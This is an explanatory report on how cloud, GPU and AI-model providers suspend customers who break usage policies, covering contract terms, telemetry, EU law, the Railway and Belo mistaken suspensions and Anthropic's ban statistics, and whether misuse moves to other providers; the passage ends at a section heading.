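# Suspending AI compute customers who break usage policies, and whether the misuse moves elsewhere

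## Who can cut off an AI customer, and how to tell whether misuse has moved

Training an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or running one for many users, takes large numbers of specialised chips, which many organisations rent because they are so expensive to buy. A company that supplies computing power is a compute provider. Most are cloud companies, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Some are GPU clouds, smaller companies that mainly rent out graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most AI runs. Chip sellers, which supply the cloud companies, also count as compute providers. A downstream customer is anyone who uses the computing power, directly or through another company's service.

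Providers' terms include a usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with the service, such as attacking other people's computers. If a provider catches a customer breaking the policy, it can suspend the account the same day or give the customer a fixed time to fix the problem. Immediate suspension stops the misuse sooner, but it does more damage if the provider has made a mistake or if thousands of blameless people depend on the customer's service. Neither choice achieves much if the customer opens an account with another provider that monitors customers less closely.

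### From the chip to the user

The supply chain begins with a chip seller, usually Nvidia. Cloud companies and GPU clouds buy the chips, install them in data centres and rent them out. Model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use those chips to train AI models, then sell access to the models. Resellers buy access to chips or models and sell it on, often inside an app with a different name. The end user comes last. One company can fill several of these roles. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud and develops models.

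Each company can cut off its own direct customers. Cutting off users further down the supply chain is harder, and it is hardest for the chip seller. Nvidia's *No Backdoors No Kill Switches No Spyware* states that the company's GPUs do not and should not have kill switches, which are built-in controls for disabling a chip remotely. Wccftech reports that Nvidia gave the same assurance about the tracking software it now offers, which customers install themselves. So Nvidia can refuse new orders but cannot turn off chips it has already sold.

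A chip seller can learn where its chips are. On 30 November 2026, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, Nvidia announced that some overseas AI clouds must run its tool for verifying which chips they hold and where, and that it would check sites after delivery. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make location checks a legal requirement. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) notes that the bill would not give anyone the means to disable a diverted chip. One of its sponsors, Representative Bill Foster, plans a stricter proposal for 2027 that would require every advanced chip to verify a licence before going online, which would amount to an off switch. For now, a chip seller's leverage over its customers' customers comes from its control of future supply. Nvidia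 used that leverage in November 2026, when it told data centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, though Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* calls the effect of that demand unclear.

A cloud company has far more direct control because the machines are in its own buildings. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of how it could use that control. The paper argues that governments should use compute providers as intermediaries in regulating AI, much as they use banks against money laundering. It rates closing a customer's account as "highly feasible" and notes that providers widely do this. But a provider cannot today stop one model and leave the customer's other work running without looking at the customer's code or data. The provider's strongest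 tool therefore stops all of a customer's work, and suspending a reseller's account also shuts out every user behind it.

Developers that run their own models and answer requests over the internet can be more selective, closing one user's account or refusing one type of request without cutting off everyone else. They lose this control over any model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) they publish for download, because anyone with suitable chips can then run a copy. A reseller can also remove a single user, but the developer or cloud company that supplies it may know only the reseller's name.

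### What a cloud company can see

Cloud companies promise not to read what customers store and run, except to keep the service working or when the law requires it. They still collect a good deal of data. Heim and colleagues examined the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six providers. The data they found that providers collect falls into five kinds.

| Kind of data | Examples | Do providers hold it? | Can customers disguise it? |
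|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, billing address, card details, internet addresses | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Groups of machines | Power use, network traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, at a cost in performance |
| Single machines | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some do | Partly, at a cost in performance |
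| Content | Code, data, model settings | No, by design | Does not arise |

Providers also meter traffic entering and leaving their data centres. From all this data they can work out how much computing a customer has used. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), a proposal for auditing cloud companies, builds on the work of Heim and colleagues to give a formula that multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the share of that peak actually used, the seconds of use, and the number of chips. For example, a hypothetical customer running 1,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, at 40% of peak for 30 days would use about 10^24 operations. Billing records supply every figure except the 40%, which the provider has to measure or assume.

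Providers can also estimate what kind of work a chip is doing. Regulators care most about whether it is training a model or doing inference, which means running a trained model. In 2024 Heim and colleagues cited classifiers that identified AI workloads with 95% accuracy, but warned that a 5% error rate might be too high because a provider could report an innocent customer to a regulator. Accuracy has improved since. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, using routine readings such as power, temperature and how busy the chip was. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a probe on the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and distinguished training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy. Their method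 needs no cooperation from the chip's operator. Even at 98.2% accuracy, a provider would mislabel about 180 of every 10,000 workloads, assuming customers' workloads resemble the test set.

The larger difficulty is that these labels describe the type of computing, not its purpose. Generating sexual deepfakes and generating catalogue photographs both count as inference. Most usage policies depend on purpose, so a cloud company will often need to hear of a breach from someone else, such as a victim, a journalist, the police, or a model developer that can see the requests. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers whether cloud companies could check content automatically when customers rent hardware and run their own models. Such checks might require advances in confidential computing (hardware that lets a customer prove one fact about its work while keeping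 the rest secret), and it is doubtful that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable. Cloud companies may still be able to detect misuse that needs unusually heavy inference. For example, someone who uses AI to search large amounts of software for security holes could leave a visible pattern in the usage figures.

### Four roles, unevenly filled

Heim and colleagues want compute providers to act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers. Providers already do the first job fairly well. Their locks, guards and network defences keep out opportunistic thieves, though probably not a state-backed hacking group. They also keep records, because they need them for billing.

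Verification is patchier. It includes checking what customers are running and know-your-customer checks, which establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for. The paper's case study was US Executive Order 14110, which the government rescinded in January 2025, as Rahman and Tajdari note. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department had also proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programmes, according to its export control bureau, BIS. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the rule as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. Export law has since introduced part of this duty. Under a November 2026 rule, BIS expects chip exporters to keep records of the customer checks that foreign data centres carry out, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*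 (2026) explains.

Providers mainly enforce their own terms. Heim and colleagues surveyed US law in 2024 and found no explicit authority for making a provider stop a foreign customer from training a model that somebody might later misuse. The decision to cut off a customer is therefore mostly a private one, made by a company under a contract it wrote. That company may not be neutral. Some cloud companies invest in, or partner closely with, the model developers they serve, and Heim and colleagues warn that these ties give both sides a reason to collude on false reports. The same ties would probably make a provider slower to suspend a developer.

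### The possible responses, from lightest to heaviest

1. Warning. The provider tells the customer which rule it appears to have broken, and the service continues.
2. Restriction. The provider switches off or limits some services while the account stays open. It might stop the one workload that worries it, reduce the number of chips, or slow the customer's access during an investigation, much as a bank holds a suspicious payment.
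3. Suspension with a remediation period. The provider names the breach and sets a deadline, and it blocks the account only if the customer has not fixed the problem by then. Contracts often call this time a cure period.
4. Immediate suspension. The provider blocks the account first and hears the customer's explanation afterwards. It can still restore the service.
5. Termination. The provider ends the contract for good, and the customer has to take its business elsewhere.
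6. Report to the authorities. This can accompany any of the other steps. It brings in people who can search premises and prosecute, which no cloud company can do.

Graduated enforcement starts near the top of this list and moves down if the breach continues, though grave cases can go straight to the heaviest measures. Heim and colleagues would add a process for appeal and corrective action to any government-run scheme.

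A remediation period gives customers time to fix the fault, but a dishonest customer can use that time to copy its data and arrange another host, so that the misuse continues with little interruption after the suspension.

### Displacement and deterrence

Displacement is misuse that continues with another provider, account or tool because the first provider cut it off. The easiest form is opening a new account with the same provider under a different name, which is hard to prevent because customers can fake much of their identity data. The customer can also move to another provider, perhaps in a country with looser rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites as a weakness of know-your-customer checks that a customer can spread its work over several providers at once. Someone banned by a model developer can use a rival's model or download a free one, and a customer with enough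 money can buy its own hardware. Customers can also switch from buying hardware to renting it. Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips appeared able to rent time on them in other countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

Researchers writing on compute regulation have mostly predicted how much misuse will move rather than measured it. Heim and colleagues expect that if one country tightens its rules alone, malicious actors and high-risk projects will go where scrutiny is lower. They call for research into how far businesses would go to avoid oversight. They are more hopeful about the largest training runs. If regulators set a reporting threshold just above the size of current models, and the next generation needs ten times as much computing, a developer would have to split its work among more than ten providers to stay under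 the threshold, and few providers are big enough to help. That argument does not apply to a deepfake app or a fraud ring, which needs only a few chips and can get them from almost anyone.

A cutoff can also reduce misuse by other customers, who hear of it and stop or never start. This deterrence is harder to observe than displacement because its result is misuse that does not happen.

A provider that suspends a customer is badly placed to tell whether the customer gave up or moved to another provider, because its own records show use dropping to zero in both cases. Answering that question takes other providers' records, or the total number of victims or attacks before and after the suspension. A rise in misuse at another provider is weak evidence of a move if misuse there was already growing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests a platform on which cloud companies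 would share information about customers' computing use, since a customer evading limits could divide its work among them. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that trade secrets, and possibly competition law, are obstacles to such sharing.

### The arithmetic of a cutoff

Suppose a share d of the misuse resumes elsewhere and does r times as much harm there as it did before. Harm after the cutoff is then d × r times its old level, so it has fallen by a fraction 1 − d × r, or risen if that number is negative. r can exceed 1 if the new provider ignores complaints or lacks filters the old one applied, and can fall below 1 if the new service is slower, more expensive or harder for the public to find.

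In one invented example, d = 0.6 and r = 1.2, so the product is 0.72 and harm falls by 28%. In another, d = 0.9 and r = 1.5, so the product is 1.35 and harm rises by 35%. Harm stays the same when r = 1/d. The cutoff therefore increases harm if nine tenths of the misuse comes back in a setting more than about 11% worse than the old one, or if six tenths comes back in a setting more than about 67% worse.

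The formula compares steady levels, so it leaves out the harm avoided while the customer looks for a new provider. If the misuse in the example with the 35% rise takes three months to resume, harm over the first year is 1.35 × 9/12, or about 1.01 times what it would have been without the suspension. In the example with the 28% fall, the same delay brings the first year's reduction to 46%. If the suspension also deters other customers from misuse worth a share g of the original harm, the overall reduction is 1 − d × r + g. A g of 0.35 would cancel the 35% rise even with no delay.

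After a termination, the first provider keeps its old records of the customer but receives no new ones, a loss that does not fit into the sum. Heim and colleagues list tracing an incident to the people responsible as one of the main purposes of record keeping. If the customer has moved to another provider, that company holds the new evidence, and it may keep fewer records or refuse to hand them over. If the customer has moved to its own machines, no cloud company sees its chip hours, power use or payments. Under a restriction, the first provider still sees all three.

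## What cloud contracts let a provider do

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud all reserve the right to suspend a customer immediately, and so do smaller companies that rent out AI chips. They differ in how much warning they promise in ordinary cases and in how much of the customer's work they may stop.

Under its Customer Agreement (2026), AWS may suspend services "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that a customer poses a security risk, could expose someone to legal liability, may be committing fraud or is in material breach of the contract. Microsoft promises reasonable notice in its terms for online services, which include Azure, unless it believes it must suspend immediately. Under the Google Cloud Terms of Service (2025), Google asks the customer to correct a breach of the usage policy and may suspend if the customer has not done so within 24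 hours. CoreWeave, one of the largest GPU clouds, may suspend a customer's reserved chips as soon as it discovers a material breach, according to its Terms of Service (2022). San Francisco Compute, a marketplace for time on GPUs, claimed the right in its 2025 terms to suspend any account without notice and for any reason.

| Provider | What can trigger suspension | Notice and time to fix the breach first | When the provider can skip that time | How much it may suspend |
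|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Security risk, possible liability or fraud, material breach, non-payment, insolvency | Notice, but no waiting time | Does not arise | Any or all services |
| Azure (Microsoft) | Breach of the usage policy | Reasonable notice, no set length | When it believes it must act immediately | Only as much as reasonably necessary |
| Google Cloud | Breach of the usage policy, security threat, legal duty, late payment | 24 hours for usage-policy breaches | Security threat, suspected intrusion, legal duty, or breach of a list of restrictions | All or part of the customer's use |
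| CoreWeave | Breach of its terms or usage policy, non-payment | None for usage breaches | Does not arise | Anything from one file to the whole account |
| San Francisco Compute (2025 terms) | Any reason | None | Does not arise | The whole account |

### Time to fix the problem, before or after suspension

AWS can suspend a customer before giving it time to fix the problem. If the customer has not fixed it within 30 days of the suspension, AWS may terminate the contract. If the problem cannot be fixed, AWS may terminate immediately. AWS can choose instead to leave the service running, send notice of a material breach and terminate if the customer has not cured the breach after 30 days, but misuse could continue during that time. A suspended customer still owes any fees AWS bills for the suspension period.

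Google's 24-hour clause offers less protection than it seems to, because a separate clause lets Google suspend a customer immediately for breaching any of a list of restrictions, which include violating the usage policy. Read literally, both clauses cover every breach of the usage policy, and Google can choose which to apply. A customer could argue in court that the 24-hour promise must have some effect, but only after being suspended. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, shows no change to either clause between Google's June and September 2026 versions, but it does show a change to the termination terms. Google previously had to allow 30 days to cure a material breach before terminating for it. Since September, it may terminate immediately if it reasonably determines that a customer's breach is incurable.

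CoreWeave adds a financial penalty for customers who have reserved chips in advance. It may cancel the order from the end of the month in which the breach occurred. It refunds the unused months, but recalculates the months already used at its higher on-demand price and sets that against the refund. Suppose a customer has prepaid $1.2 million for a year, the on-demand price is 50% higher, and the breach comes in the fourth month. The eight unused months are worth $800,000. The four used months now cost $600,000 instead of $400,000, so even if CoreWeave deducts only the difference, the customer loses $200,000 of the refund and gets $600,000.

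Cloud contracts limit a provider's liability for suspending the wrong customer. AWS accepts no liability for lost profits or for the unavailability of its services, and caps most other claims at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months for the services concerned. Google and CoreWeave set similar caps. A customer suspended without having broken the rules therefore bears most of the cost of the mistake, and liability alone gives a provider little reason to wait when it is unsure whether a customer has broken them.

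### Data and the users behind the customer

After an ordinary termination, AWS keeps the customer's data for 30 days and allows retrieval once the customer has paid its bills. It makes no such promise when it ends a contract because of a breach. CoreWeave offers a recovery period of up to 30 days after an account closes. If the customer has asked for deletion, CoreWeave then deletes the data within 180 days. AWS makes customers responsible for their own backups. Any customer, honest or not, that keeps a recent copy outside AWS can reopen elsewhere within days.

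Providers also hold customers responsible for what their users do. AWS treats anything a customer allows its users to do as the customer's act, and a customer that learns of a violation must immediately suspend the user responsible. AWS may itself suspend that user's access or suspend the customer. Microsoft holds Azure customers responsible for their users' compliance with its usage policy. Google sets additional requirements for businesses that mainly host other people's content. They must publish rules on prohibited content, keep a public channel for complaints, review complaints promptly and remove content where appropriate.

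When the customer is a reseller or an app company, fixing a violation often means removing a few users, and the provider has to rely on the customer's account of what it did.

### Google Cloud's procedure, step by step

Google Cloud customers divide their work into projects, each with its own owners, machines and data. If a customer's project contains a phishing site, a fake page that tricks visitors into giving away passwords, an intruder may have put it there without the customer's knowledge.

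1. Detection. Google's *Policy violations FAQ*, an older help page, describes algorithms that look for suspicious projects by comparing their resources and behaviour with those of legitimate and malicious customers. For its own generative AI services, Google also runs automated safety tools and may log a customer's prompts for review if the tools detect possible abuse.
2. Warning. Google emails the project's owner to explain the problem and how to fix it. In a security emergency it may suspend without any warning, as Google notes in the FAQ.
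3. Repair. The customer removes the phishing pages and checks its logs for signs of an intruder. The contract allows 24 hours, though Google tells project owners in its suspension guidelines that they must fix a violation immediately.
4. Appeal. Google asks for the cause of the problem, the steps taken to resolve it, whether the behaviour was intentional, whether someone had compromised the project, and a billing account number. Customers use this form both to report a repair and to dispute the accusation, and they can file it after a warning as well as after a suspension.
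5. Suspension. If the customer does not fix the violation, Google may suspend the project, which stops all the work running in it.
6. Review. In the older FAQ, Google promised an answer to an appeal within two business days. Google now says only that it reviews the appeal and replies with a decision.
7. Restoration or deletion. Google lifts the suspension once the customer has resolved the problem. If a project stays suspended for nine months, Google marks it for deletion and deletes it fully about 30 days later, though some stored data goes much sooner.

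Google may also block a customer who consistently breaks the rules from all of their cloud projects, while leaving other services, such as Gmail, open. Suspending a billing account stops every project that the account pays for. In the most serious cases, Google disables the person's entire Google account, including email and photos. Even then, a project with another active owner keeps running. This keeps a business from losing its systems because of one employee, but it also means that banning one person may not stop a group.

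The deadlines favour Google. If it sends a warning at 6 p.m. on a Friday to a customer that has done nothing wrong, it may suspend the project from 6 p.m. on Saturday, even when the customer appeals within minutes. Even if Google still kept to two business days, its answer would not be due until Tuesday evening, so the customer could lose three days of service. Some customers report waiting longer. In *Urgent*, a post on Google's community forum, a company said it had submitted two appeals for a client, a week apart, and heard nothing. In *Project repeatedly suspended*, a 2019 forum thread, a user named Henry complained that a hobby project was shut down for two days with no notice and no apparent reason. Both posts give only the customer's side, and neither shows how common such delays are.

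The other providers describe less of an appeal process. AWS's suspension and termination clauses include no appeal, and CoreWeave's terms and usage policy include none for usage breaches. For Microsoft, an answer in the support thread *buisness account disabeled by microsoft for policy* directs the customer to open a support ticket and ask for a review.

### Do smaller providers watch less?

The information cloud companies publish only partly supports the common assumption that a customer banned by a large company will be watched less closely at a smaller one.

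The large companies require little to open an account. AWS requires a valid email address and form of payment. Google makes customers of Workspace, its office software, verify an email address or domain, but the same clause sets no such condition for customers renting computing power. CoreWeave asks customers to declare that they are not on US sanctions lists or in certain sanctioned countries. It also requires bank transfers for invoices of $20,000 or more, which leave a better record of the payer's identity than card payments do. None of these terms describes a check of identity documents.

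Their usage rules are broadly alike too. CoreWeave's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021) bans fraud, malicious software, attacks on other computers, and sexual images obtained or shared without consent. It also forbids customers from hiding their identity. The policy predates the boom in generative AI, but it is broad enough to cover much of the misuse that followed. *Vast.ai GPU Cloud Computing Resources* (2025), the GPU marketplace's index of its own pages, lists terms of service with usage rules and a compliance page. That page does not cover monitoring of customers, only the security certificates and privacy law that concern how safely Vast.ai and its partners handle customers' data.

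The providers differ most clearly in how they detect abuse. Google describes a dedicated team of engineers and security experts, and offers a public form for reporting abuse. CoreWeave describes no abuse team or automated scanning in its terms or usage policy. It reserves the right to investigate suspected violations but "has no obligation" to do so. A gap is to be expected, because larger companies can spread the cost of an abuse team over far more customers.

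Some cloud companies promise customers less privacy once they suspect misuse. AWS's promise not to access customers' content has no express exception for enforcing its usage policy. CoreWeave, however, may read any information it reasonably believes necessary to enforce its terms, and Google may review a customer's applications and data when it investigates a possible breach of its usage policy.

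On a marketplace, the company that takes the order does not own the machine. Nanos, Nishball and Patel complain in *Vast.ai*, a review written for a rating of GPU clouds, that customers generally learn where a machine is but not who runs it. Someone trying to stop an attack from such a machine may have to find both the owner and the marketplace. The owner can see the machine's power use and network traffic, while the marketplace is more likely to have the renter's name and payment details. Each could miss a pattern that a single company with all the data would notice.

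So a provider's size is a poor guide to how well it knows a particular customer. CoreWeave sells computing power to OpenAI and Meta under individually negotiated contracts, and it probably knows far more about both than AWS knows about someone who signed up with a card. The evidence for laxer monitoring is stronger for small customers of small providers, who have no account manager and, judging by the published terms, no abuse team watching them. A deepfake app or a fraud ring would usually be this kind of customer. But these comparisons are based on documents, and a provider can monitor closely without publishing how.

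### What EU law adds

The Digital Services Act gives customers in the European Union some protection that the contracts leave out, even if the provider is based elsewhere. Article 17 applies when a hosting service suspends or terminates a customer because information the customer provided is illegal or breaks the provider's terms. The provider must give the customer a clear and specific statement of reasons by the date the suspension takes effect. The statement must cover the facts relied on, any use of automated tools, the legal or contractual ground, and how the customer can seek redress. A provider with no electronic contact details for the customer is exempt.

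A hosting service stores information provided by a customer at the customer's request, and the Act's introductory recitals give cloud computing as an example. Article 17 therefore applies to AWS, Azure and Google Cloud. It very probably also applies to CoreWeave and other GPU clouds, because a rented machine stores the customer's code and data, and Article 17 has no exemption for small companies. It does not apply to chip sellers, which store nothing for their customers. Article 17 requires more of the providers it covers than the contracts do. Google promises to give reasons only on request, and AWS promises notice without specifying what the notice will contain.

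The duty in Article 17 applies only when a provider suspends a customer because of the customer's information. It plainly covers a suspension for storing illegal deepfake images, but not one for unpaid bills. It is less clear whether it covers a customer suspended for using rented chips to attack other people's computers, because the provider objects to what the customer did more than to anything it stored.

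Article 23 covers far fewer compute providers. It applies to online platforms, which are hosting services that also distribute their users' information to the public, such as social networks and app stores. A platform must suspend users who frequently provide manifestly illegal content, for a reasonable time and after a warning. In deciding, it must consider the amount of illegal content, its share of everything the user posted, its gravity and, where possible, the user's intent. Under the recitals, a cloud service that provides the infrastructure for someone else's website or app does not become a platform merely because that website is public. So a company that only rents out computing power has no duty under Article 23 to warn a customer before suspending it. A public library of downloadable AI models would probably count as a platform, unless the company running it qualified for the small-business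 exemption.

### How providers use these powers

Providers rarely publicise suspensions, so much of what outsiders know comes from people who have handled them. CloudPundit's January 2021 blog post *Are B2B cloud service agreements safe?* draws on its author's time running an internet provider's abuse department, two decades of reviewing contracts, and conversations with clients of the research firm Gartner. Its main claim is that providers want revenue and try hard to avoid terminating customers over policy violations.

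How a provider responds to a breach depends on how the customer signed up. Customers who accepted standard terms online have gone through little or no vetting, and CloudPundit reports that some providers presume they intend to commit fraud until proven otherwise. These customers face automated enforcement and sometimes immediate suspension, though heavy spenders with a long history get more latitude. When a customer has a negotiated contract, the provider usually assumes the breach was an accident, explains the problem and often helps to fix it. Providers also frequently exempt these customers from automated enforcement.

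Negotiated contracts can also include longer cure periods, which give the customer more time to fix a breach, and some governments seek terms that bar suspension. The usage policy is harder to negotiate, but a large customer can fix which version applies. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI defines the usage policy as the one attached to the contract. CoreWeave also attached a usage policy to its contract with Meta. Ordinary customers accept a policy that CoreWeave can change at any time by posting a new version.

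This is a reasonable way to guess who is acting in good faith. A fraudster with a stolen card is more likely to sign up online than to spend months negotiating with a sales team. But this approach also makes providers most patient with the customers who pay them most, and those customers can afford the most computing power. If one of them deliberately misuses it, the provider starts by assuming the misuse was unintentional.

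According to CloudPundit, some customers wanted more than 30 days to deal with a hacked machine, but providers insisted on immediate action because the machine endangered others. AWS normally acts against only the machines or services involved in a violation, although its contract allows it to suspend everything. Some providers use a version of "three strikes", in which they first warn customers, then suspend or terminate them for repeated breaches, even if those customers negotiated their contracts.

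This account comes from one well-placed observer, whose contacts were mostly businesses able to pay for professional advice, and it dates from before AI companies became some of the largest buyers of computing power. Contracts have since shifted slightly in providers' favor, at least at Google, which no longer gives 30 days to a customer whose breach it judges impossible to fix.

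## Two mistaken suspensions: Railway and Belo

In May 2026 Google Cloud suspended Railway, a company that hosts other people's websites and apps, during an automated sweep against abuse. A month earlier Anthropic had cut off access to its AI model Claude for Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm. Both providers reversed their decisions within a day, but the suspensions had already caused considerable damage.

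### Railway

Railway runs developers' code, partly on its own machines and partly on machines rented from Google Cloud and AWS. More than three million users host about 10 million services and databases there, according to TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026). The Stack's *Google Cloud goes rogue again* (2026) reports that Railway says it spends about $2 million a month with Google Cloud, so it was a large, established customer.

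*Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), written by two Railway employees, gives a timeline of the 19 May suspension. Railway's monitoring raised an alarm at 22:10 UTC, and by 22:19 staff had found that Google had suspended the company's main account. They filed an urgent ticket and contacted their account manager at Google, which restored access at 22:29. The timeline is inconsistent, because it also puts the suspension at 22:20, a minute after staff had discovered it. Either way, Railway had its account back within about 20 minutes.

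Restoring the account did not bring Railway's machines back. Google's disks were not all ready until 23:54, and its network was not ready until about 01:30. Railway then restarted its own systems in stages, because a backlog of jobs could have overwhelmed them. GitHub, the code-hosting site that many users log in through, began limiting Railway's requests when too many arrived at once, which locked some users out again. Railway says the outage ended at 06:14, about eight hours after it began.

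The outage also spread to apps on machines Google did not control. Railway's own hardware and the machines it rented from AWS kept running all night, but Railway's network looked up each app's location in a directory hosted on Google Cloud. The network kept temporary copies of that directory, which began to expire at 22:35. Eventually nobody could reach any app on Railway, in any region.

Users also could not fetch their backups, because they needed Railway's dashboard or API and both were offline, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026). Anyone without a copy elsewhere had to wait. One business customer told InfoQ that it had made an emergency move to Azure.

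Railway accepts responsibility for a design that let one supplier's decision stop everything. It had reason to know of this weakness. InfoQ reports that in February 2026 Railway had admitted that single failures tended to spread through its systems. A better design would have reduced its losses. But a provider deciding whether to suspend an account usually cannot see what depends on it, so it cannot count on the damage ending when it lifts the suspension.

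### Whether Google gave warning

Khanduri and De Arkland write that Google's action was automatic, covered many accounts, and was taken without contacting individual customers beforehand. But TechRadar, without naming its source, reports that Google had seen a surge in abuse across many accounts, particularly cryptocurrency mining, and had already warned the affected users that it might lock them out. Google had issued no public explanation when InfoQ wrote about the outage.

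Both versions may be partly true. Google could have warned the customers in whose accounts it saw mining, then mistakenly suspended Railway along with them. Railway knows whether it received a warning but is unlikely to know what Google sent to others, and TechRadar does not report that Google warned Railway specifically. The two companies also seem to remember the response differently. Railway complained to the press that Google took nearly an hour to engage, but by its own timeline it regained access to its account seven minutes after filing the ticket.

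The quick reversal supports Railway's claim that the suspension was a mistake, but it doesn't show what triggered the suspension. A platform that runs code for millions of strangers is an attractive place to mine cryptocurrency, and mining by one of its users would look to Google like mining by Railway, though there is no public evidence that this happened. Google also tells customers that mining usually follows a break-in, so a sweep for mining will also catch many customers whose accounts were hijacked.

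Google had faced the same complaint eight years earlier. In June 2018 an anonymous customer wrote that an automated system had shut down its services over suspicious activity. The Register's *Google Cloud Platform reins in bot-driven account suspensions* (2018) reports that Google apologised and promised to stop automatically suspending established customers who paid by invoice for suspected fraud. Customers who paid online would get five days to fix a problem, and a second person would review the remaining cases before Google suspended anyone. Those promises concerned fraud, so Google may never have thought they covered a sweep against mining. Its current contract gives customers 24 hours to fix usage-policy breaches, with exceptions.

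### Belo

On Friday 17 April 2026, Anthropic revoked access to Claude for more than 60 accounts at Belo. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* quotes Anthropic's email, which referred to "a high volume of signals" that violated the usage policy. Anthropic did not name the rule or describe the signals. To appeal, Belo had to fill in an online form.

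Belo's chief technology officer, Patricio Molina, complained on X that the company had lost its conversation histories, its saved instructions for Claude and the connections between Claude and its other software, or at best had lost access to them indefinitely. Anthropic restored the accounts after about 15 hours. Molina wrote that the suspension had apparently been a false positive. Business Today's *Never put all your eggs in one basket* (2026) attributes that description to Anthropic.

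Anthropic wrote in the same email that its team had reviewed the signals to validate the system's findings. If that is accurate, human review did not prevent the error. A reviewer who sees only the signals the software selected may have little basis for rejecting its findings, but Belo could have explained what its staff were doing if Anthropic had asked.

It is unclear why Anthropic restored the accounts. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) says the cause could have been Anthropic's own review or the bad publicity, and mentions other users who said they had been submitting the same form for months without result. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, an anonymous poster, alpinisme, described a similar ban on about 70 people at an agricultural technology company, though nobody has confirmed the story. The poster said that each employee received a separate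 email, which at first made it look like a personal ban, and that the company's administrators had no warning and were still waiting for an answer a day later.

Publicity may have helped at Google too. In November 2026 a support engineer at Railway posted a notice that Google had suspended his personal account, which had probably been used together with other accounts. Google restored it within hours, and a Google DeepMind employee attributed the suspension to a long-inactive account coming back into use, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Google Account Suspensions a 'Four-Alarm Fire'* (2026). Customers without an audience may wait longer, and their cases are less likely to become known.

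Molina advised other companies not to rely on one AI provider. He conceded that a second one costs money, because staff need training on both and the connections to other software take more work to maintain. The risk of a mistaken suspension therefore raises costs even for companies that never suffer one. It also pushes honest customers to keep a spare provider, which makes them harder to tell apart from customers who keep one because they expect a ban.

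### Why few reversals do not mean few mistakes

On its Transparency Hub page, Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans each half-year. It reported 1.1 million for late 2024, 690,000 for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and 1.45 million for the second half. The latest total, for January to June 2026, is 11.4 million, about eight times the previous one (Anthropic, 2026).

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as share of appeals | Overturned, as share of bans |
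|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Anthropic reports overturning about 42,000 of its latest 11.4 million bans, or 0.37%, but the share that were mistakes could be higher or lower. A mistaken ban counts as overturned only if the customer appeals and wins. Suppose 2% of the bans, or 228,000, were mistakes. If a third of those customers appealed and 55% of them won, Anthropic would have overturned about 42,000 bans. The total would be the same if only 0.37% of bans were mistakes and every wrongly banned customer appealed and won. The true share could be even lower if Anthropic also reinstated some customers who had broken the rules.

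The success rate of appeals is no better a measure, because people who appeal are not typical of people who are banned. Someone who opens thousands of throwaway accounts has little reason to contest each ban. Such accounts could make up most of the total, in which case the error rate among ordinary customers could be much higher than the overall rate. If 10.4 million of the bans fell on throwaway accounts and all the successful appeals came from the other million, Anthropic would have reversed 4.2% of its bans on ordinary customers, not counting wrongly banned customers who never appealed.

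Some reversals happen outside the appeals process. OpenAI once announced on its status page that an issue had led to incorrect suspensions, and restored the accounts without waiting for each user to appeal. Someone replying to vrbarros in *Suspended from Antigravity & Gemini Code Assist*, a complaint on Google's AI developer forum, announced an automated "unban" of all affected users of Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool. Anthropic does not state whether its totals include such corrections, or whether Belo would count as one overturned ban or more than 60.

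The jump from 3.3% to 10.6% of appeals could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes in 2026, or that it reviewed appeals more generously. Until August 2025, Anthropic attributed the bans only to breaches of its usage policy, but the 2026 editions also mention its consumer and commercial terms and its policy on supported countries. The totals do not distinguish bans for fraud from bans for logging in from an unsupported country.

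A provider could estimate the share of its bans that were wrong by drawing a random sample, including bans nobody appealed, and having reviewers examine the full evidence without knowing what the first reviewer decided. To calculate the false-positive rate, which is the share of innocent customers who are banned, the provider would also need to know how many of its customers were innocent.

### Blameless users behind one account

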